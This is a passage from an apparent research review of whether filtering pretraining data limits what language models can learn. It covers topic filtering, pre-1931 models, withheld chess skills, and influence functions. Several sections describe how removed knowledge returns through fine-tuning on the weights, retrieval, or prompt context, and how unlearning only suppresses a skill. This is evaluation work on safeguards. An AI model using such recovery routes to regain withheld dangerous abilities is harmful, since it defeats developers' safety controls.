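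They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. To imitate a faulty filter, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few of these stories got through. With the new method, its Spanish improved more slowly, but its English was somewhat worse than with filtering. The Spanish probably improved more slowly because the set-aside part of the model was already good at Spanish, so it absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories. Measurements of which weights changed during training support this explanation.

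This method makes a model's training data an unreliable guide to what the model can do. The model was trained on Spanish stories throughout, but it was bad at Spanish after the deletion.

### Putting the subject back

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing subject. *Deep Ignorance* did this with 305 million tokens of scientific text related to the filtered subject. The fine-tuning amounted to less than 0.06% of the original training and took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models substantially resisted learning the subject throughout the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Earlier methods, which try to suppress a subject in a finished model, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid one such method, known as circuit breaking, but did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

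Other experiments needed less fine-tuning to bring a subject back. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. After fine-tuning that included 85 million tokens of biology, it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles. A model whose training data also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 92 million, as did a model trained with the researchers' own method. A model trained on all the articles and then put through an unlearning procedure, which tries to erase a subject after training, needed only 13 million.

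Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. Their largest document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to relearn the subject as a model that had been through unlearning. The ratio was 3 when the model read medical words but was not trained to predict them, and 13 when it never saw them. As their models grew, the fine-tuning needed to relearn the subject also shrank relative to the original training.

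The studies disagree partly because they measure recovery differently. Shilov and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, count a subject as restored when the model predicts text about it as well as an unfiltered model does. Much of that predictive ability depends on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly from any papers in the field. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on particular facts, many of which the fine-tuning text may not have stated. The paper also notes that a better fine-tuning attack might recover more than its own did.

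Putting the missing information in the prompt is much easier than fine-tuning a model on it. To test whether filtered models could use such information, *Deep Ignorance* took 1,000 abstracts of scientific papers on the filtered subject and had another model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models had never learned the facts, but they did well when the abstract was in the prompt because they could find the answer there.

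Circuit breaking was better at preventing this, because it disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, including when the subject appears in the prompt. Adding it to the filtered models made them less able to answer correctly, even with the abstract in the prompt. But every defence, alone or combined, failed when the model was fine-tuned and then tested with the abstract supplied.

A model connected to a search engine could find such a passage itself, so filtering would protect only against the use of information that is hard to find. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the model may then add little danger, since a person could use the same search engine. That argument is reasonable when the task is to look up a fact, but weaker when the task also requires applying the information faster or more skilfully than the person could.

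The test barely required the models to apply what they read, since each question had to be trivial to answer with the abstract at hand. Good scores therefore show that the models could read a short passage and match it to an answer, but not whether they could follow a long manual for an unfamiliar procedure.

### Models that stop at 1930

Leaving out everything after a certain date removes many subjects at once. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Since there were no digital computers in 1930, the model should not have seen any modern computer code.

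For comparison, the team trained a modern twin on recent web pages. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's list of models, confirms that the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of training compute. Comparing these two models supports a narrower causal claim than the comparisons in the filtering studies, because almost everything about their training text differs. The old text differs in subject and style and has many more copying errors. A gap in performance between the twins therefore shows that the data matter, but not which of these differences caused it.

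The copying errors alone have a large effect. Every page from before 1931 had to be scanned and converted to text by software that makes many mistakes with old books. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of compute, a model trained on this kind of output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70%.

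The choice of test questions also affects the comparison. talkie scored below its twin on standard tests, but many of the questions required knowledge that nobody had in 1930. Removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

### Can a model from 1930 write Python?

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python programs. They used HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written problems on which GPT-3 scored zero. Each prompt included a few other Python functions as examples, and the researchers scored the models by pass@100.

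The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts but solved a few problems, and their scores rose slowly with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program already in the prompt.

The most interesting success is on a problem called decode_shift. The prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task is to write the function that decodes it. With the letters numbered from a = 0 to z = 25, the encoding function adds 5, divides by 26 and keeps the remainder, so letters near the end of the alphabet wrap round to the beginning. For example, y is 24, and adding 5 gives 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, the number for d.

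talkie's answer was the same line of code with the plus sign before the 5 changed to a minus. For d, this gives 3 − 5 = −2. In Python the remainder of −2 on division by 26 is 24, so the result is y, as it should be. This single change works partly because of how Python handles negative numbers. In C, another programming language, the remainder would be −2 and the program would return an underscore instead of a letter. Nothing suggests that the model knew about this difference.

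Levine and colleagues say the answer suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which undo one another. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. A model that copied the example and changed the sign by chance in 1% of attempts would solve the problem at pass@100 about 63% of the time. A useful check would be whether the model changes the sign less often when the instructions don't ask it to decode anything.

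Even on the generous reading, Python was the only thing the model needed that its training lacked, and the prompt supplied an example one character away from the answer. Ciphers that shift the alphabet date from ancient times, and a library of books from before 1931 almost certainly describes them. The model's training also covered addition, subtraction and the idea of decoding a message.

*talkie-1930-coder* describes a later project that gave talkie much more help, fine-tuning it on 100,000 step-by-step records of software repair. The researchers then tested the model on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which require it to find and fix real faults in existing Python programs. It completed an average of 20 tasks, or 4.5%, over five runs. This is a low score, but the tasks are much harder than writing a one-line function, and the original model had learned its English from books and newspapers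 printed before 1931.

The fine-tuning taught both the language and the way of working, so this should not count as an untrained ability. The result does suggest that a model pretrained without any code can still learn some programming. To find out how much the missing text hurt performance, we would need the modern twin's score after the same fine-tuning.

### Other historical models, and leaks from the future

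Several other groups have trained models on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text up to 1913. They also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models that a team of economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946.

Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with talkie, GPT-1900, which learned from text written before 1900, and two models trained on modern text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of school science questions and on a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25%.

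| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Among the three historical models, those with later cutoffs are also larger, so the table can't separate the effect of the extra years from the effect of size. It does show how much ability a model can lose when its training text is old and scarce. On the everyday scenes, talkie did only about as well as GPT-2 XL, though it has more than eight times as many parameters.

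Some of the gap came from the wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues kept only the scenes that needed no modern knowledge, such as those about cooking and fishing, and this barely changed the scores. They then had another model rewrite about 2,000 of these scenes in 1800s prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The rewritten scenes were only a selection, so they may also have been easier or harder in other ways. But the drop for Qwen3-4B shows that an unusual style alone can make a model do noticeably worse on a familiar subject.

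Filtering by date is also difficult. talkie could name the American president of 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and it could give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues say such information can get in through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one of them about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other long-running series. The library catalogue gave the year a series began, so a volume printed decades later could be mistaken for a text from before 1913.

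To measure such leaks, Luo and colleagues asked each model about 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025. On the more lenient of two marking schemes, the conversational version of talkie showed knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. However, it showed knowledge of only 53.3% of the events before the cutoff, which it was supposed to know. If it recalled leaked events equally well, about 1.7% of the later events would have been in its training data. This correction matters more for weaker models, which could have been trained on a lot of text about later events and still fail to recall them.

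Post-training can also introduce modern material. The talkie team took its first question-and-answer examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's replies. After this process, an earlier version of talkie answered in the style of internet lists.

Given these leaks, Levine and colleagues go too far in describing models like talkie as free of contamination by construction. HumanEval problems are still very unlikely to have reached the model through mislabelled library books. For the programming test, the premise that the material was absent from pretraining is therefore about as secure as it can be with real text, even though it fails for some facts about the 1930s and 1940s.

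### Facts and procedures

The filtering studies seem to support the premise that training data limits what a model can do. When researchers removed a subject from the data, the models knew less about it, sometimes scoring no better than chance. With token filtering, the gap between filtered models and their unfiltered twins widened as the models grew, and fine-tuning did not always close it quickly. Rathi and Radford have good reason to treat pretraining data as a powerful way to control what a model can do.

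But most of these tests measure knowledge of facts. A model that hasn't read which drug treats an illness, or enough related material to infer it, has to guess. A procedure can sometimes be worked out. Someone who has never seen a decoding function can write one if they understand how the encoding works. Poor scores on exam questions are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could put together an unfamiliar procedure from familiar steps.

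Rathi and Radford acknowledge part of this problem. Their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but ideally they would remove any text that improves medical ability. A passage on statistics with no medical terms might help a model interpret a drug trial, but a filter for medicine would leave it in.

The strongest evidence for the limit premise on procedures is the programming test, where talkie and smaller related models had 100 attempts and could do little more than edit the examples. These models had the arithmetic and logic but still could not program, which supports the premise, but they also lacked almost every component of programming, including loops, lists and the idea of giving instructions to an electronic machine. They had learned from badly copied text, and a few examples in a prompt can teach only a little Python. A fairer test would give a stronger model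 a full manual and let it run its programs, as researchers have done with rare programming languages.

Finding a new way around a security measure is more like the decoding problem than a medical exam. The steps are likely to draw on ordinary knowledge of networks, programming and the system in question, all of which recent web text covers extensively. If a developer removed only the documents that describe the technique, the training data would still contain this background knowledge. None of these filtering experiments tested a model trained on data filtered in that way.

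The models were also small and were tested with little help. Those in *Deep Ignorance* were not trained to follow instructions and answered single questions without tools, although some prompts included an abstract. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in the prompt. The benefit of filtering, which grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters, could then shrink.

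## Withholding a single skill, and what it costs to add it later

The filtering studies don't show how much of a skill comes from examples of that skill and how much comes from the rest of the training data. Marosi and Antal tried to measure this for narrow skills, such as replying to check in chess, and then measured how much data a model needs to learn a withheld skill later. Their paper is a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and most of its models are small.

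### Keeping the text but dropping the lesson

Many of the experiments use chess, where a program can determine exactly which moves are legal. The language models are trained on lists of moves from online games, with one token per move. When an enemy piece attacks the king, which players call check, the only legal moves are to move the king to safety, capture the attacker or block its path. The player to move is in check in about 7% of positions.

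The target of a prediction is the token that came next in the text. Target thinning leaves the text unchanged but skips a chosen share of one skill's targets during training. The model still reads every reply to check as part of the game so far, but training doesn't adjust the weights to make the skipped replies more probable. Rathi and Radford did much the same when they let a model see medical words without training it to predict them.

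The share of targets kept is f, so a model with f = 1 is fully taught and one with f = 0 is never taught. Competence at replying to check is the probability the model gives to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gives to legal replies and moves that leave the king exposed.

Marosi and Antal compare models at equal background loss to allow for differences in general progress. Background loss is the average prediction error, in nats, on everything outside the thinned targets. At a loss of 2 nats, the model gives the correct move a probability of roughly e^(−2), or 14%, and at 1.6 nats roughly 20%. If two models have the same background loss but one is worse at replying to check, the thinning is the likely reason.

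In chess models with 9.7 million parameters, keeping only 10% of the targets for the skill delayed its acquisition. These models reached 70% competence only when their background loss was 0.40 nats lower than that of fully taught models at the same competence. Skipping an equal number of randomly chosen targets caused no delay. The delay barely changed with model size, up to 3 billion parameters.

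Real filters remove whole documents rather than individual training targets. To imitate one, the researchers removed whole games containing a check until the same share of replies to check remained as with thinning. This caused 78% to 87% of the delay that thinning caused, so thinning seems to be a reasonable stand-in for filtering, at least in chess.

### How far behind the model falls

The theory treats a prediction as a weighted vote among training targets from similar positions. Suppose that, for one kind of position, the replies to check contribute 20 votes, all for legal moves, since players can't leave their king in check. The rest of the training data contributes one vote for a legal move and one for a move that exposes the king. The odds of a legal reply are then 21 to 1 in a model trained on all the replies to check and 1 to 1 in a model trained on none of them. In a model trained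 on half of them, the odds are 11 to 1, exactly halfway between.

Writing O(f) for the odds when a share f of the targets is kept, the rule is

O(f) = f × O(1) + (1 − f) × O(0)

The rule is linear because none of the skill's targets are moves that expose the king, so removing them changes only the legal side of the odds.

Let t be the corpus support, which is the number of votes for legal moves from the rest of the corpus for each vote from the skill's own targets. In the example t is 1/20, or 0.05. The never-taught odds are then t/(1 + t) of the fully taught odds, here 1/21. Substituting this into the rule gives

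O(f) / O(1) = f + (1 − f) × t/(1 + t) = (f + t)/(1 + t)

Taking natural logarithms gives the shift in log odds caused by the missing lessons:

shift = ln[(f + t)/(1 + t)]

Log odds are measured in logits, and losing one logit divides the odds by about 2.7. With half of the targets kept and t at 0.05, the shift is ln(0.55/1.05), or about −0.65 logits.

In the chess models, t fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. The table gives the resulting shifts at a single position.

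| Targets kept | Early in training (t = 0.15) | Later (t = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| 10% | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| None | −2.0 | −4.2 |

The never-taught model's odds of a legal reply are therefore about 8 times worse than the fully taught model's early on, and about 68 times worse later. Both models improve at the skill, but the fully taught model improves faster.

The deficit widens much less when some of the targets remain. As t approaches zero, the shift for a model that keeps 10% of them can't fall below ln(0.1), or about −2.3, while the shift for a model that keeps none has no lower limit. A filter that misses a tenth of the relevant material should therefore be much less effective on a well-trained model than a complete filter.

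Measured competence pools the probabilities from thousands of positions, some much easier than others. This shrinks the shifts to between 55% and 67% of their size at a single position, but the pattern is the same.

To test the formula, Marosi and Antal worked out t using only fully taught and never-taught models, then predicted the results for models in between. For 15 small chess models, the typical error was 0.04 logits. Leaving out the corpus support would have raised it to 0.92.

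The formula was less accurate when the researchers trained models on Othello games, chemical formulas, nested brackets and web text. With no fitted parameters, its predictions were off by 0.26 to 0.80 logits for five skills in these domains, and by 1.7 logits for a bracket-matching skill. Fitting its parameters to each skill reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42 logits. Corpus support fell during training for every skill tested, so the evidence for a widening deficit is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

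### Replying to check without having seen one

Chess models that were never taught the withheld skill often ignored a check. One with 64 million parameters put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been under attack, compared with 2% for the fully taught model.

These models had still read replies to check, though they were never trained to predict them. In a stricter test, the researchers trained models only on the 9% of games in which no check ever occurs, then showed them the first check in games they had not seen. In 65% to 68% of those games, the legal reply the models rated most probable was the move actually played, compared with 68% to 71% for fully taught models. Choosing a legal reply at random would match the player's move 29% of the time, and always choosing the legal reply most common in chess generally would match it 41% of the time.

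That result overstates how well the models did, because the ranking leaves out illegal moves. They chose well among legal replies but gave those replies only 45% to 52% of their total probability, compared with 85% to 91% for fully taught models.

A better test of whether the models had learned the rule uses pairs of positions. Both positions offer the same two moves, but only the first move is legal in one position and only the second is legal in the other. A model that ignored the board would prefer the same move in both positions, so it could never be right both times. Models trained without checks were right both times in 65% to 78% of pairs, with the largest model doing best, compared with 93% to 97% for fully taught models.

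The likely explanation is that games without checks still contain most of the rule behind correct replies to check. Players may never expose their own king, so a piece that shields the king from attack can't move out of the way. When the researchers also withheld the targets in positions like this, corpus support fell by an estimated 63%. Removing two random sets of positions, 29% and 16% of the total, reduced it by 33% and 19%.

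### Where the other data did not help

Transfer between closely related skills sometimes failed completely. The researchers took a model trained on chess games without checks and trained it further on 3,072 replies to knight checks. Knights jump over other pieces, so no piece can block their checks. The model's probability of a legal reply to new knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, its probability of a legal reply fell from 39% to 35%, as it did after the same amount of practice on ordinary moves. Practice on blocks raised that probability to 89%.

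The practice may have taught the model to move the king or capture the attacker rather than the general aim of ending the attack. However, each kind of practice had only one run, and the player had to block in only 92 test positions.

The failure was even clearer with chemical formulas in SMILES, which writes a molecule as a line of text. In C1CCCCC1, the two 1s show that the first and last carbon atoms join to form a ring. A model never trained to predict the closing digit gave it a probability of 0.0004 and usually predicted another atom instead. The model had read closing digits throughout its training, but learning to predict the other symbols was almost no help in predicting these digits.

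But the model picked up the skill very quickly once the lessons were added back to its training, although the first test would have suggested that it was almost incapable of writing rings. After two training steps, it gave the closing digit a probability of 0.36. Those two steps included about 3,400 closing digits, estimated from the text's average rate.

### The cost of adding a skill later

To measure this cost for replies to check, Marosi and Antal took never-taught models at different stages of training, put the missing targets back, and continued training until each model gave 60% of its probability to legal replies. The acquisition cost is the number of tokens this took, divided by the number a new model of the same size would need to reach the same level.

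How long a model takes to learn a withheld skill depends on how much general progress it has already made. A model taught the skill from the start reaches the 60% level at a certain background loss, called the acquisition loss. If a model that was never taught the skill starts lessons before its background loss has fallen that far, it usually doesn't learn the skill until the loss reaches about that point. If the lessons start later, it learns much faster.

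The researchers measure how far past this point a never-taught model is by looking at a fully taught one with the same background loss. Suppose the fully taught model gives legal replies 80% of its probability. Its log odds are then one logit above the 60% level, so the never-taught model is one logit beyond the acquisition loss. For chess, the fitted cost is roughly

cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 − 1.12s)

where s is the number of logits beyond the acquisition loss. At s = 0 this is about 30%, and at s = 1 it is about 2%. The table shows the corresponding fits for two other skills.

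| Skill | Cost at the acquisition loss | Cost one logit beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Replying to check | 30% | 2% |
| Matching verbs to subjects in web text | 24% | 3% |
| Closing rings in chemical formulas | 38% | 10% |

The 64-million-parameter chess models needed fewer training steps to reach the level when the targets returned later. They took about 91 steps when the targets returned after 97 million tokens of training, about 7 after 193 million, and about 2 after 644 million. Those 2 steps covered about 270,000 tokens, including roughly 20,000 replies to check.

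These figures exclude some preparatory training. The saved models lacked the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its updates, so the researchers first ran 50 steps without any of the missing targets. At the most advanced checkpoints, the additional training was at most 0.1% to 0.8% excluding these steps, and 3.1% to 7.5% including them.

### Is it just faster learning in general?

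A more advanced model might learn anything faster, including skills its earlier training did not specifically prepare it for. To test this, the researchers invented a control rule by shuffling the names of the moves. Whenever the player was in check, the target was the shuffled name of the player's move. The shuffling never changed, so the rule was as predictable as the real one.

Models trained from scratch needed almost the same number of tokens to learn each rule. Pretrained models that had never been taught the skill needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the shuffled rule as the real one, so their earlier training had prepared them for the real rule in particular.

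The general benefit was also large. Near the end of its training, a 9.7-million-parameter model learned the real rule with 0.8% of the tokens needed from scratch. The shuffled rule took 12.7 times as many tokens as the real one, but that was still only about a tenth of what it would take from scratch. A well-trained model might quickly learn even an arbitrary technique, although it would learn faster if the technique fitted what it had already learned.

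### Why a score near zero is a poor guide

A developer who finds that a model scores near zero on a withheld skill can infer little from that score about how hard the skill would be to add. Marosi and Antal studied 207 runs that started from very low scores, comparing pairs in the same domain to see which run had acquired the skill with less training. The starting score put the pair in the right order 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Background loss was right 77% of the time, and distance from the acquisition loss was right 85% of the time.

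The most accurate of these measures requires a second model that has been taught the skill, which a developer might not want to train if the skill is dangerous. Background loss is easier to measure, and developers could also use smaller models to estimate the distance.

Scores can stay low even when a small change to the network would raise them. In one experiment, researchers recorded how the returned targets had changed the weights of 64-million-parameter chess models, then added the same change to later checkpoints of the same run without any more training. The change was only 1.5% of the overall size of the weights, but it raised the probability of legal replies from 37–48% to 58–65%. Earlier checkpoints gained less, and models that had started from different random weights gained almost nothing.

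This suggests that the later checkpoints already contained most of what the skill needed. Testing them without further training could not reveal that.

### Capitals and Rust

In one test, the researchers withheld the training targets that gave a country's capital soon after the text named the country, then restored them at different checkpoints. Starting from the last three checkpoints, one model reached the chosen level of performance with 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that a fully taught model had needed from scratch. A second model, trained from different random weights, needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Neither model reached that level from the three earlier checkpoints before the experiment ended. The largest models in the study had 7 billion parameters.

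The researchers again tested a shuffled version, in which each country had a fixed but wrong capital. Learning these capitals took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true ones when training started from the first model's last checkpoint, compared with 1.3 times as many from scratch. The models had evidently picked up something about the true answers beforehand. But their training text had contained those answers throughout, so this doesn't show that a model can work out facts that its text never contained.

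The experiment with Rust, a programming language, was closer to ordinary filtering. The researchers removed documents until about 3% of the Rust text was left. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a matching model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text, about 0.2% of which was Rust.

The model closed half of the accuracy gap after 9.4 million tokens, or 2.1% of the number its twin had needed to reach the same accuracy. If Rust appeared at its average rate, those tokens included only about 21,000 tokens of Rust. But the model had already read about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter had missed. Counting those raises the figure from 2.1% to 28%.

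The filtered model took longer to learn to write working programs. The researchers asked both models to write 212 short functions, ten times each. At the start, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled (could be translated into a program the computer could run), compared with 45% of the twin's. After 126 million tokens, well after the gap in predicting Rust terms had halved, the filtered model's figure was only 20%. After 500 million tokens it was 37%, against 41% for the twin. Only 6.3% of the filtered model's attempts and 7.6% of the twin's passed the accompanying tests.

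The delay matters because almost all the other results in the paper concern single predictions. A model can learn to predict the words of a programming language before it can combine them into a correct function. Bypassing a security measure may take many more steps than writing one of these functions, so the small amount of training needed for single predictions may underestimate how much is needed to add such an ability. The Rust result also comes from one filtered model, trained on less than 4 billion tokens before Rust was added back to its training data, which is very little for a model of its size.

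The claim that skills become easier to add as models improve also has an exception. Twelve models with 20 to 300 million parameters were each trained without documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of them closed half of the accuracy gap with their twins, which had been trained with those documents, using 1.9% to 7.5% of the domain text the twins had needed. The larger models did not need a smaller share than the smaller ones, but their target was higher because their twins were more accurate.

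### Never taught or made to forget

Developers can also let a model learn a skill and then try to remove it. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that were never taught to reply to check with models that had once known how. Some of the models in the second group had continued training without the relevant targets until the skill faded. Others had gone through unlearning, which used further training either to make the correct replies less probable or to disrupt the model's internal representation of the positions.

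When all of the targets returned, models that had never been taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the required level as models that had lost it, although both started from the same probability of legal replies. When only 10% of the targets returned, the never-taught models reached that level in 5 of 13 cases. The models that had lost the skill reached it in 51 of 52 cases, including 26 in which they were already at that level before any targets returned.

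That early recovery came from training on unrelated positions. Within 12 steps of this training, models that had been made to unlearn the skill by lowering the probability of correct replies regained a competence of 81% to 91%, while models never taught the skill changed by less than 3 percentage points. Unlearning had apparently suppressed the skill without destroying what produced it.

Models never taught to close chemical rings needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had had it removed. For matching verbs to subjects, the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.7, but there the removal methods had left more of the skill in place. As in the filtering studies, omitting a skill from training was generally a stronger defence than removing it afterwards, though adding the skill did not take very much training in either case.

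Withholding a skill does less to prevent a model from learning it later if a few of the skill's training targets remain. Chess models trained with 3% of the targets later needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models trained with none.

### How much fine-tuning is enough?

These quick recoveries seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Marosi and Antal point out that this was equal to only 0.055% of those models' pretraining tokens, whereas the figure for their Rust model was as high as 13%. By this comparison, the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* may have been too short.

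But the two percentages count different things. All of the fine-tuning text in *Deep Ignorance* was about the filtered subject. The 13% counts all 500 million tokens the Rust model was trained on after the filter was removed, but only about 1.1 million of them were Rust, equal to about 0.03% of its earlier training. If we count only relevant text, the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on more of it, both in total and as a share of pretraining.

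It may be more useful to compare the dose with the relevant text that an unfiltered model would have read. For Rust, the dose was again about 13% of that text, because Rust made up the same fraction of both streams. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of documents, or about 46 billion tokens if they were of average length, and the fine-tuning text was less than 1% of that. But many of the removed documents were probably irrelevant. If only a tenth of the removed text was relevant, the dose was about 7% of the relevant text.

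The amount of later training may therefore explain part of the difference, but how much is unclear. The tests also differed: the Rust figures measure text prediction, while *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. The Rust filter left 3% of the Rust material in the training data, and the chess results suggest that even this much makes a skill easier to add later. Neither study gives a general figure for how long filtering would stop a determined user with access to the weights from adding the skill.

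### Losing a rule whose examples remain

A model can lose an ability even when its training data supports it. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained models with 11.5 million parameters and tested whether they followed a girl's name with the right pronoun. After "Sue cried because", for example, "she" should be more probable than "he".

One model trained on web text got 94% of these tests right by step 925 but almost none by step 3,500, even though the data hadn't changed and examples of the rule kept appearing. "He" is more common than "she" in that text overall, and this simpler pattern gradually displaced the rule. When the training text was a collection of children's stories, where girls' names and "she" often appear together, the rule survived in all nine runs.

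Li and Sreedhar suggest that filtering could have the same effect, by weakening the support for a rare rule until the model loses it "without deleting a single example". This is an inference, because their experiment edited the children's stories instead of filtering them. They changed "she" to "he" after girls' names. When they changed every instance, the rule disappeared in all three runs. When they changed about 44%, which made supporting and opposing examples roughly equal, the rule weakened but did not collapse in any run. These edits turned examples into counterexamples, which is a stronger intervention than removing them.

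Adding examples back did not work. The researchers put sentences with girls' names and "she" into the web text, up to three times as often as they appeared in the stories. No run recovered the rule without failing the study's other checks. Concentrating the extra sentences early in training didn't help either. One model got every test right while it was receiving the extra sentences, then lost the rule when they stopped.

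This is almost the opposite of what happened when Marosi and Antal returned their missing targets. One difference is that their chess models faced no strong competing pattern, because players never make illegal replies to check, whereas the language model kept training on web text with sentences that favoured "he". The added sentences also used different names from the test, so the model had to apply the rule to other names, while the returned chess targets came from the same range of positions as the test.

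Model size probably matters too. Li and Sreedhar found the same rise and fall in the smaller Pythia models, a public family with saved checkpoints from throughout training, but the collapse disappeared by 410 million parameters. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep both the common pattern and the exception. Still, finding examples of a technique in the training data does not establish that the finished model can use it.

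## Tracing abilities back to the documents that taught them

The experiments so far changed the training data and measured what the model lost. Researchers can also start with something a finished model can do and look for the documents that taught it. The strong reading of the limit premise would look plausible if they could trace every problem the model solved to a document containing the solution. It would be wrong for any solved problem they traced only to related material.

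### What an influence function estimates

The exact way to measure what one document contributed is to delete it, train the model again and compare the two models' answers. With millions of documents, that would take millions of training runs. An influence function is a statistical tool that estimates the result from the finished model alone. It gives the change in an answer's probability if one document had counted slightly more or slightly less in training. The calculation has four steps:

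1. Take an answer the model gave and work out how a tiny change in each weight would alter the logarithm of its probability.
2. Work out which tiny changes in the weights would make the document's own text easier to predict.
3. Adjust those changes for the rest of the training data, since a weight that many other documents hold in place will move less.
4. Multiply each weight's adjusted change by its effect on the answer, and add up the results.

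In symbols,

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the weights, f for the log probability of the answer and L(z, θ) for the prediction error on document z. ∇ means a list of slopes, one per weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the total training error change as the weights change, and it gives the adjustment in step 3. A positive result means the document made the answer more probable.

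A model with one weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the "documents" are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and training sets the weight to the value that minimises the average squared error, which is their mean, 3. Deleting the 6 and retraining would lower the weight by 1.5. The influence function predicts a fall of only 1, because it extends a straight line from the effect of a very small change. The prediction has the right direction but is a third too small. With 1,000 documents, it would be only 0.1% too small.

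For a language model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error, but developers usually stop earlier. Even a perfect estimate would only describe the effect of removing a single document. If fifty documents teach the same trick, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though the model would not learn the trick if all fifty were removed.

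### Answers to facts, methods for mathematics

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied influence functions to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematics covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and equations with one unknown. They chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time. They then estimated how each of 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens in total) had affected the probability of the model's written answer, including its working.

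For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found 7.4% of the answers with the smaller model and none with the larger one, and even those few had to be pieced together from steps in separate documents. For 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, the sample did contain answers to individual steps, but in documents that ranked below the top 500.

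The documents that ranked highly for the mathematics questions often showed how to solve them. The top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a short JavaScript function that returns the equation of the line through any two points.

Ruis and colleagues also checked whether the same documents influenced answers to different problems. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that strongly influenced one answer tended to have a similar influence on answers to the same kind of problem with other numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly showed none either, so similar wording doesn't seem to be the main cause of the correlation. The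 shared layout of the worked answers accounted for some of it.

The paper says these documents supply "procedural knowledge", meaning knowledge of how to reach an answer, whether as a formula, a program or a worked example. This counts partly against the limit premise, because a model doesn't need to have seen the slope between (2, 3) and (5, 15) to calculate it. A document with the general formula can help with any pair of points. But the influential documents did contain the method, and the study gives no example of a model that worked out how to find a slope without having read about slopes.

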